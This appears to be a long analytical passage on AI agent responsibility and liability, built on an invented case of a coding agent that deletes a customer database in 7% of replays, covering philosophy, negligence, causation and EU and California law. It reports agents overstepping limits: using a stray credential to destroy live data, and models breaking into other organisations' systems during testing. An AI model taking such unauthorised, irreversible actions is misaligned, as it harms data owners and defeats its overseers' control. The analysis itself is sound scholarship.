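An AI agent could be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. If the hypothetical coding agent picks up stray credentials in many different tasks, that habit is attributable to it at least in a thin sense. Answerability is harder to establish, because agents' accounts of their own reasons are often wrong. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a post on an online forum, points out that before language models, anything that could give reasons could also be held to account, so nobody had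 to ask whether something could do the first without the second. A commenter replied that a model cannot make amends or pay a penalty, and does not persist as one coherent thing. These are mainly obstacles to accountability.

### Did the agent know what it was doing?

If you turn on a light in a hotel room and cause a short circuit, you are not to blame, because you could not have known. Philosophers call the requirement behind this excuse the *epistemic condition*. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives it a formal definition. An agent that performs action *a* is responsible for outcome *o* if it had control over *a*, if *a* caused *o*, and if it believed that it could have avoided responsibility by doing something else. To avoid circularity, Beckers replaces the last requirement with a comparison of probabilities. There must be an alternative *a′* for which either

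$$\Pr(o \mid a) > \Pr(o \mid a')$$

or

$$\Pr(o \mid a) = \Pr(o \mid a') \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(a \text{ causes } o) > \Pr(a' \text{ causes } o)$$

These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs before it acts. Usually the first line is enough. The second line deals with cases like a firing squad in which every member is sure the others will shoot. None of them thinks that holding fire would save the prisoner, so under the first line alone nobody would be responsible for the death.

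Suppose the coding agent thinks there is a 30% chance the volume holds live data, and that asking for permission carries no risk. Deleting the volume then raises the chance of a loss from 0 to 30%, so the agent meets the condition. A suspicion of 0.1% would also be enough, though the agent's *degree* of responsibility, as Beckers defines it, would be much lower. But if the agent is certain that the volume belongs to staging, it does not meet the condition, even if it was careless to be certain.

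We would not so readily excuse a person who was certain only because they had not looked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes *derivative* responsibility, which we trace back to an earlier time when the person met the conditions for responsibility. The coding agent could have listed the volume's contents first, and we could fault it for not doing so if it had some reason at that point to think it should check.

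Intervention tests provide evidence about what an agent knew. In the invented tests, the steady agent almost never deleted the database once a note said that there was no other copy. If it had already believed this, the note should have made little difference, so without the note it probably did not know what it was destroying. The result that shows the agent responding to reasons therefore also gives it an excuse. The erratic agent deleted the database about as often with that note as without one, so it has no such excuse unless it overlooked the note.

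Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program as under the system's control, but does not try to settle whether the system has the right kind of control. Beckers also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on factors such as how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to avoid it.

### Moral understanding and punishment

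An agent can know that a volume holds customer data without understanding why destroying it would be wrong. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, whom a sadistic dictator raises to be just like himself. JoJo does what he wants and is happy with who he is, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his cruelty is wrong. Watson adds that blame is a form of communication and loses its point if the other party cannot understand the message. List, too, thinks that responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. T. M. Scanlon and other *attributionists* disagree, holding that we can blame people for acts that reflect their judgments even if they could not have recognised that the acts were wrong.

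If a coding agent stops because of a harm to strangers that has no bearing on its task, that is some evidence of moral competence, though a sceptic will say that the agent is only imitating morally competent people.

Some philosophers think that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues on similar grounds that a machine can be morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. He would count docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and only if we would owe it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. The step from blame to punishment is questionable, because we can blame the dead, whom nobody can punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead treats guilt partly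 as an error-correcting mechanism, which a machine might have too. When others criticise us, guilt makes us revise how we think about the situation in which we chose badly.

Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart went further and argued that blame is justified by its effect on future behaviour. On this view, a coding agent might qualify as responsible, because criticism can change what it does for the rest of a run. But the effect normally ends with the run unless someone stores the criticism or retrains the model. R. Jay Wallace objects that such theories leave out the attitude that makes blame more than a useful incentive. These theories also make it hard to distinguish blaming an AI agent from giving it corrective training.

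### Keshet's case against blaming language models

Keshet argues that language models are the wrong kind of thing to blame. The argument covers models built on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*.
2. Such agency requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity for *self-attributed action*.
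3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters to responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, and so lack that kind of free will.
5. Therefore, they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Unlike someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed herself to a course of action, and we can ask her to justify it. "Intentionality" here means being *about* something, and it is intrinsic if the meaning exists for the thing itself and not just for people who interpret it. Self-attributed action means taking one's actions as one's own. For example, a person who makes a promise can later recognise that she broke it, and can stand by what she did or repudiate it.

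Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Keshet supports it by arguing that the network computes probabilities and the software draws a token, and that nothing in this process deliberates or endorses the result. Keshet thinks the same is true of reasoning models that produce several candidate answers and pick the most common one.

Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, and the 14 deletions in 200 runs are not evidence of 200 choices. But the fourth step does not follow. The network's computation before and after the random draw could amount to a choice even if the draw itself does not. A description of neurons firing would not mention deliberation either, but we do not conclude from this that people never deliberate.

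In an appendix, Keshet answers four objections, including one from functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, whatever they are made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's input-output behaviour does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output, so this reply works better against behaviourism. If a state inside the model arose from evidence that the volume was live and made the agent more cautious, a functionalist could call it a belief. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis and suggests that models lack it because they have too little contact with the world through senses and movement. This claim is more definite, but it fits coding agents less well because they also learn from whether their commands work.

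Keshet accepts the compatibilists' standard of reasons-responsiveness and ownership, but says that models follow statistical correlations instead of reasons. A model can do both, because a statistical mechanism can change its behaviour in the right pattern when the reasons change, as Kimi K2.5 partly did. Keshet could reply that the model does not recognise reasons *as* reasons, but this reply again relies on intrinsic meaning, which a replay cannot measure.

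Keshet's answer to Dennett is stronger. We can predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs, but that does not prove that it has any. The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, yet be unable to reconcile the two. Engineers could test part of this by showing a model both statements, asking it to resolve the conflict, and checking whether it keeps to its answer in a later task.

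Others think that current or near-future systems can deserve blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that some realistic AI systems can be blameworthy in a sense already established in philosophy. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy argues that models are open to persuasion and have about as much free will as people, whose actions also depend on things they did not choose. He sets aside whether models are conscious because he cares more about what holding them responsible would achieve.

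### What exactly would we blame?

Even if an AI agent can deserve blame, it is unclear whether the blame would belong to the single run, the weights, the character the model presents, or the whole deployed system.

timfduffy leans towards the specific instance of the model that made the choice, since instances share little or no memory. If we blame single runs, 14 of the invented runs are guilty and 186 are innocent. Every replay is then a new individual, so resampling tells us about the accused only by way of near-copies in the same position. It is also hard to hold a finished run to account. Engineers can reload the log and ask for an apology, but the apology may come from something that has only read about the deletion.

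The weights last longer, but the same weights produced all 200 runs, including the harmless ones. With these weights, the agent has a 7% chance of deleting the database from this starting point, and that chance would have been the same if the run in question had turned out well. We do not usually blame people for an act just because they had some chance of committing it.

When people scold an AI agent, they usually address its character, the named assistant with a certain manner and professed values. But a developer can keep the name and manner while replacing the weights, or use a system prompt to give the same weights a different character. The whole deployed system, including the prompts, permissions and surrounding software, deleted the database. But people chose most of its parts, so blaming the system often means indirectly blaming those people. The weights and system prompt together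 may be the best thing to test for reasons-responsiveness, but that does not make them a fitting target of blame.

Resampling makes the problem harder to avoid because it evaluates a policy, whereas we blame an agent for an act. If we blame the agent for its policy, we have to blame it equally in the 186 harmless runs, so we aren't really blaming it for the deletion. If we blame it only in the 14 runs that ended in deletion, random numbers determine whether it is guilty.

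The bad runs arguably differ in more than their outcome, since in each of them the agent decided to use a credential that it should have left alone. If a run can contain anything like ill will, that decision is a good place to look for it. But a different draw from the same policy would usually have produced a different decision. Human wrongdoing may involve luck of this kind too, though with people we can at least dispute whether the part that wasn't luck was up to them.

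### Is anyone else to blame?

If we cannot blame the agent, perhaps we cannot blame anyone. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines create this problem. We normally hold the operator responsible if a machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings, and the operator did not control it either. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap* because nobody has enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it does.

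Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, its commander did not control the choice, and the machine cannot suffer punishment. He compares it to a child soldier. The child is autonomous enough to make it doubtful that the commander is responsible for everything the child does, but not autonomous enough to bear the responsibility alone.

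But Sparrow accepts that if autonomy only means unpredictability, the commander may be like an artillery officer, who takes responsibility for stray shells by deciding to fire. Testing can put a company in a similar position. The company cannot predict which run will delete the database, but if it had done the 200 runs beforehand, it would have known that about one in 14 does. Deploying the agent anyway, without a separate backup, would be reckless. If a coding agent's weights stay fixed while it works, such tests are also more informative for it than for Matthias's lift.

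*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) argues that there is no responsibility gap when someone was careless or malicious. If an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, she is to blame for any injuries it causes, even though she could not predict its behaviour. A gap would exist only if everyone had taken due care and the system's autonomy was what cleared them of blame. Königs thinks that nobody has explained when this happens, and that such gaps would not be very worrying if they did occur.

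Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a very limited agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Königs objects that the definition doesn't specify the details that determine whether the human would be responsible. Himmelreich denies that these gaps arise, as does Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that they exist and argues that we should sometimes welcome them.

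Another response is to design systems so that no responsibility gap opens. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of human control on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. The account has two conditions, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand its capabilities and be suitably placed to take moral responsibility for it.

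The notes on the storage volume test for tracking, since they show whether the agent's behaviour changes with how much the company needs the data. But an agent can respond well to immediate reasons and still miss broader ones. A self-driving car may brake whenever it should and still fail to reflect the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A coding agent may respond to every error message and still ignore the company's policy of never risking customer data to save time.

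Replays cannot test tracing, because tracing depends on what people understood. At PocketOS, for example, Crane did not understand what his token could do. Having someone approve every command is not enough if that person approves commands faster than they can read them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point that involving a human does not ensure that the human is effective.

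Baum and colleagues argue that the person who deploys an agent should be strictly *answerable* for it. If something goes wrong, the deployer owes others an explanation, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Victims would then have someone to question, though that person may not be to blame.

### Whom do people blame?

Many people already blame AI systems. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that participants on average rated AI-driven systems above the midpoint of the blame scale. They also blamed a team of a human and a robot about as much as a team of two humans. If they agreed that nobody is responsible in such cases, they should have rated the mixed team near the bottom of the scale.

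*It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind. It also says that AI systems make convenient scapegoats because they do not suffer the usual consequences of blame, and cites earlier evidence that people blame AI systems more when doing so serves their own interests. This does not show that blaming an AI always takes blame off people. The equal ratings for the two kinds of team show no overall reduction in blame, though having a robot on the team might still have shifted blame among its members.

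These findings show how people react, but not whether their reactions are justified. On one reading of Strawson, there are no facts about responsibility apart from our practices of holding one another responsible, so if blaming AI were widespread, that might be enough to make it appropriate. Fischer and Ravizza object that this would put a group's practices beyond criticism. We would want to be able to criticise the practice of blaming AI when, for example, a company calls its agent "rogue" to distract from its own lack of backups.

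### Testing a particular accusation

Suppose an investigator finds an email in the agent's files saying the company will soon replace the agent, and accuses it of deleting the database out of revenge. The engineers remove the email and run the task another 200 times, and the agent again deletes the database in 14 runs (the numbers in this case are invented). This counts strongly against revenge as the main cause, though with so few runs the email could still have raised or lowered the deletion rate by about five percentage points. The original run might also have been unusual, so the engineers should check whether the agent's plan in that run mentioned the email.

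The engineers then restore the email and remove a line saying that the repair is urgent. Deletions fall from 14 to 2, which suggests that urgency was part of the motive. The engineers should also try rewording the line, in case the original wording encouraged the agent to ignore its other instructions.

If a person had deleted the data in a hurry, we would probably blame them for carelessness but not for malice. We can blame the agent for carelessness only if it isn't exempt from blame altogether. Keshet and timfduffy could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether it is exempt.

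## Can these tests establish legal liability?

Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI agent, so a court does not have to decide whether one deserves blame. Liability falls on people and companies, and it mostly depends on what they could have done. In the invented example, the company might sue the developer for the loss of its database and offer the 200 replays as evidence. The 7% deletion rate would measure the risk the developer created, and intervention tests could show how much a safer design would have reduced it.

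### Negligence

Someone is liable in negligence if they owed another person a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. According to *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California AI bill, a defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that taking a risk is unreasonable, and therefore negligent, if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that requiring the owner's approval before any deletion cuts the agent's deletion rate from 7% to 0.5%, and that losing the database costs $100,000. The confirmation step then saves $6,500 on average each time the agent is in this situation. If that happens in one task out of 1,000, the step saves $6.50 per task, which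 is still much more than the owner's time for an occasional click is worth.

In negligence cases, courts usually compare the defendant's conduct with that of an ordinary prudent person, without asking whether the defendant was able to be more careful. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement and should not suffer for being less intelligent than others. The court held him to the ordinary standard anyway. So people can be liable in negligence even if, given their abilities, they could not have done better, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of alternative possibilities.

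Foreseeability depends partly on how rare the failure is. The developer could hardly have missed a 7% deletion rate in 200 test runs. At a rate of one in 10,000, 200 runs would have had only a 2% chance of showing a deletion, and the developer would have needed about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. But a developer whose agent is in this situation a million times a month should expect about 100 deletions a month even at the lower rate. The developer may therefore be able to foresee a deletion that a company using the agent twice a week would not expect.

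Testing also creates evidence of what a developer knew, which could tempt developers not to test. Skipping tests would be a poor legal strategy, because a court can consider what a reasonable developer would have found out.

### Would the precaution have prevented the loss?

The claimant also has to show that the breach meets the but-for test of causation. In common-law countries, the usual standard of proof in civil cases is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%.

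Imagine 1,000 sets of random draws for the invented agent. Without the confirmation step, 70 of them lead to deletion. With it, only 5 do. Even if those 5 are all among the 70, the step would have prevented the other 65 deletions, or about 93%. In general, if the deletion rate is *p* without a precaution and *q* with it, then

$$\Pr(\text{the precaution would have prevented the loss}) \;\ge\; \frac{p-q}{p}$$

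This applies the bounds on counterfactuals described earlier. The results for three invented precautions are:

| Precaution | Deletion rate with it | Probability that it would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | 0.5% | at least 93% |
| Confirmation step, but the owner approves half of all deletions unread | 3.5% | at least 50% |
| A different model | 4% | at least 43% |

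The first precaution easily meets the standard, but the second falls just short because the probability has to be above 50%. Anyone who tests a confirmation step therefore has to find out how the real owner answers such requests.

The 93% figure is exact, rather than a minimum, if the step never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened. This is plausible for a step that only blocks commands, although an agent that knows somebody will check its work might take more risks. The calculation also assumes that the replays start from the same state as the original run, and that nothing unusual happened in that run, such as a hidden instruction from an attacker. If the log shows that the agent sent a delete command and the owner testifies that she would have refused it, the court hardly needs replays. Replays are more useful for assessing precautions that change what the agent tries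 to do, such as different training.

With the different model, the probability could be anywhere from 43% to 100%, so these rates neither prove nor disprove causation. The company's lawyers could argue for 96%, the rate at which the different model leaves the data alone. They would say that this model would have written different text from the start, so the original run is no evidence of what it would have done.

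This argument applies too broadly. With fresh draws, the same model would have left the data alone 93% of the time, so delaying the run by a second, which would have changed the seed, would also "probably" have saved the database. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (Pennsylvania, 1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram. The tram would not have been under the tree if the driver had kept to the limit, but the court refused to treat speeding as a cause because it had not made such an accident more likely. Using the 7% model did make deletion more likely, but only 3 of every 7 deletions reflect the added risk. If we ignored that proportion, a developer would be fully liable for choosing a model with a 7% deletion rate over one with a 6.9% rate.

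American courts have faced a similar problem in cases about drugs and chemicals, where many treat causation as more likely than not only if exposure at least doubles the risk of the disease. By that rule, a missing precaution counts as a cause if it would have cut the invented rate to below 3.5%. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected that the rule mistakes the minimum probability of causation for the actual probability, and their objection applies equally to AI agents.

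The precision of these figures also depends on the number of runs. If 0.5% means one deletion in 200 runs, an approximate 95% interval for the 93% figure extends from 46% to 99%. With 2,000 runs of each version and the same rates, it narrows to between 86% and 96%. For the different model, 2,000 runs give an interval from 25% to 56%. Computing power costs little compared with lawyers, so there is little reason to stop at 200 runs.

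The 50% threshold gives strange results when there are many victims. Suppose the agent deletes 1,000 databases, and the different model would have deleted about 571. If courts take 43% as the probability in every case, the developer pays nobody, although its choice of model added about 429 losses. If its fault was instead leaving out the confirmation step, it pays all 1,000 victims, although about 71 would have lost their data anyway. Some American courts award partial damages for a lost chance, mainly in medical cases, and replays would make such awards easier to calculate in cases involving agents. Where two causes would each have been enough, as with the two credentials in the earlier example, neither passes the but-for test, and courts may consider whether each was a "substantial factor".

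### Defective design

Resampling evaluates a policy, so it is hard to use as evidence for blaming an agent for a single act. This matters less in product liability, because a design, like a policy, is general. Under the American Law Institute's widely cited *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. An intervention test comes close to comparing two designs directly.

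The confirmation step is probably a reasonable alternative. It is less clear that the different model is one, even apart from causation. If it finishes only 60% of the company's tasks and the original finishes 90%, the developer can argue that the safer agent is a worse product. The engineers should therefore report how often each version completes its tasks as well as how often it deletes data. In California, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) may require the developer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm.

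Two obstacles are specific to cases like this one. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. American courts also often refuse to award tort damages for purely financial losses, so companies have to rely on their contracts, and software contracts tend to limit what the seller has to pay. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) mentions that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

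### Acting through an agent

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule does not apply directly to an AI agent, because it requires a wrong committed by a legal person, and an AI agent is not a legal person.

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company might escape them by using software that has no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose applying objective standards instead. A court could treat the system as if it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which does not depend on fault. In each case, the people and companies who build and use the system would be liable. They think AI systems do not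 need the protection that intent requirements give human speakers, because fear of a lawsuit cannot stop a program from speaking.

Under this proposal, much of the philosophical dispute is irrelevant to compensation. Keshet and List disagree about whether a model can have intentions, but Ayres and Balkin's rules would give the same result either way. What counts as reasonable conduct by an AI agent still has to be decided.

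In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott argues that strict liability discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, he would judge the machine's conduct as we judge a person's, and hold the supplier liable only if the machine was negligent. Once machines are generally safer than people, he would judge people by the machines' standard too.

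Under such a standard, the 186 harmless runs would not excuse the deletion. A surgeon who has operated carefully for years is still liable for one careless operation, and using a stray credential to delete a volume without checking it is careless however rarely it happens. The rate might still help the supplier show that its agent is safer than a person, but someone would have to give human engineers the same task and count their deletions, which is much harder than replaying a model. A comparison with people could also set too low a standard. If human engineers deleted the database 10% of the time, an agent that deleted it 7% of the time would look good, even though a simple confirmation step could cut its rate to 0.5%.

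### Where the ability to comply matters

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that criminal punishment is fair only if the offender had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. A driver who has a seizure without warning lacks the capacity, and someone who commits a crime at gunpoint lacks a fair opportunity. Hart accepted that negligence can deserve punishment, but he wanted courts to ask both whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken and whether the accused could have taken them, given their own mental and physical abilities. The haystack builder lost his civil case on the first question alone, but Hart would have required an answer to the second before punishing him.

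Testers could ask Hart's second question about a coding agent. The steady agent would do better on it than the erratic one because it responds well to notes about the data. But a criminal court would ask the question only about people. A replay can help show whether the engineers who released the agent knew the risk and had a practical way to reduce it.

Intent is harder to establish. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems during testing in July 2026, and that it is unclear who is liable. The main American hacking statute covers someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The statute concerns what a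 person intended, so if nobody intended a break-in, testing the agent's motives does not establish the required intent.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it narrow.

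The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defence, and described Air Canada's attempt to use it. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

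Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), the legislature amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The law also does not make anyone strictly liable, so the claimant must prove every element of the claim.

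The developer of the hypothetical agent therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent took the credential on its own initiative. It can argue that the other model would probably have deleted the database too, that its tests before release gave no warning, or that the engineer who left a credential in a project file was at fault. Replays could support or undermine the first two arguments.

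It is less clear whether the rule bars a developer from arguing that it could not have foreseen the deletion *because* the agent acted autonomously. In May 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted another committee's view that the bill was meant to rule out such arguments. But a later amendment expressly allows evidence on foreseeability, and the final text should count for more than an analysis of an earlier version. Records of what the developer tested and found would support its argument better than general remarks about AI's unpredictability.

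### The European directive on defective products

In the European Union, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially updated product can count as new. The directive treats software as a product, and its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems, even when customers use them over the internet.

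The invented company could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. According to ActuIA, businesses that sell agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. A freelancer who uses her laptop partly for work could claim for damage to the laptop, but not for the loss of files that she also uses partly for work.

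Suppose a private person runs the same agent on her home computer, with the same invented rates, and it deletes her only copies of family photographs. She has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The agent is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The presence of a safer product on the market, such as the 4% model, is not enough by itself to make the agent defective. A warning in the manual does not make a defective agent safe. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

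A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so if the defect was in the weights, one successful claim might help thousands of later claimants. The manufacturer would argue that the defect was in one customer's system prompt or tools, which engineers could test by replaying the model with other prompts.

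The claimant can ask for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds, once she has made her claim plausible. Several presumptions also help her:

- If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
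- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these. If the alleged defect is the use of a worse model and the court has presumed causation, the manufacturer could cite the 43% figure to argue that the loss would probably have happened anyway. The claimant could reply that 43% is only a minimum. The replays would then matter most to the manufacturer, although the claimant would need them to prove causation if there were no presumption.

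A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. This would be difficult to prove for a 7% failure rate that 200 test runs would have revealed, but it might be possible for a failure that occurs only with one odd phrasing of a task. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from a software update under the manufacturer's control.

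Companies like the one in the example have to rely on contracts and national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

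### Whose statement, and whose tool?

A German court reached a similar conclusion to the Canadian tribunal on different grounds. Google's AI-written summaries of search results had falsely linked two publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held that the summaries were Google's own content and that Google was directly liable for them (LG München I, 2026). *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly liable for what they display.

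PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court ruled against Google because the summaries use their own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. None of these reasons depends on whether the model could have written something else. Replays could become relevant later, because the court issued an interim injunction against repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. To comply, Google needs to know whether its system still produces the claims, which requires more than one check if the output varies.

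Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal, so the ruling may not last. The article also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that liability could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable. Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that a Berlin court decided another case on AI search only days later. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that two German decisions take different approaches, although both depend on whether people would understand the output as the provider's own statement.

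In the United States, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson took a similar view on 25 September 2026, when he criticised companies for describing agents in human terms to avoid liability. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) makes the same complaint about the word "rogue", with the PocketOS deletion as an example. Ferguson's comparison applies most easily when an agent does what somebody told it to do. Nobody told the invented agent to delete anything, so a court would still have to examine who gave it the means and what they knew.

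Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need permanent logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced. Such logs are good evidence of people's conduct, but to replay the agent's run, engineers would also need the full text the model received, the tool results, the sampling settings and the model itself.

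### Who holds the evidence?

Different parties usually hold these materials. The company may have the log, a cloud provider may have the records of the deletion, and the developer has the weights. The company can rerun the agent through the developer's ordinary service only while the developer still offers that version. The developer may also have changed the surrounding software by then.

American discovery rules are fairly generous. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that the other side holds, which arguably includes running a model. The European Union's directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets courts protect trade secrets. Under its recitals, defendants may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the available evidence. A developer could argue that running a model 2,000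 times with a confirmation step goes beyond this duty because it produces new evidence.

The evidence may also be gone before anyone brings a claim. A claimant under the directive normally has three years from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and up to ten years after the product went on sale. Developers often withdraw models much sooner. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the weights don't include the prompts and tools used with them. If a developer deletes a model before anyone complains, it may have no evidence left to disclose, and it is unclear whether the presumption for withholding evidence would apply. Under the recitals, missing logs count as a sign of a defect only if the law required the product to keep them.

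Even with all the materials, a court might not admit the results. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert evidence to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Judges consider whether the method is testable, has a known error rate, and is accepted by other experts. Resampling does well on the first two criteria because anyone with access can repeat it and calculate the uncertainty. It does less well on acceptance because researchers still disagree about how to replay runs and seldom measure how faithful their replays are. Courts also expect an experiment to reproduce the conditions of the accident closely, so a replay that left out a temporary network fault could be inadmissible. No court appears to have ruled on such a test yet.

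Judges should also worry about selection. If 6 of 100 equivalent wordings of a task lead to deletion, each side can find wordings that suit its case, run thousands of replays with them and present only those results. Running more replays doesn't correct for this selection, though it can make the evidence look more scientific. In American courts, the parties mostly choose their own experts and can cross-examine each other's. German civil courts normally appoint the expert, who could set the wordings, the number of runs and the definition of a deletion before anyone sees a result.

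## Can these tests tell developers what to retrain?

The developer still has an agent that deletes the database in 7% of the invented runs, regardless of who has to pay for the loss. Some philosophers, including Schlick and Smart, justify blame by its effect on future behaviour. On such *forward-looking* accounts, deciding who is responsible for a deletion is closely related to preventing another.

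According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart argued in 1961 that to call someone responsible for an act is to say that they would have refrained if given a motive. Smart (1984) compares two men who give in at gunpoint. One hands a robber a charity's money, and the other, a spy, gives enemy police his colleagues' names. Smart thinks that both act freely, since each does what he most wants in the circumstances. But blaming the spy may encourage other spies to hold out, while blaming the man who gave up the money does no good. Smart suggests that a person is less responsible if neither threats nor reasonable argument can influence them.

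By that standard, intervention tests are more informative than resampling. The steady agent nearly stops deleting data when a note says there is no other copy, which shows that reasons can influence it. We couldn't learn that from its 7% deletion rate without a note.

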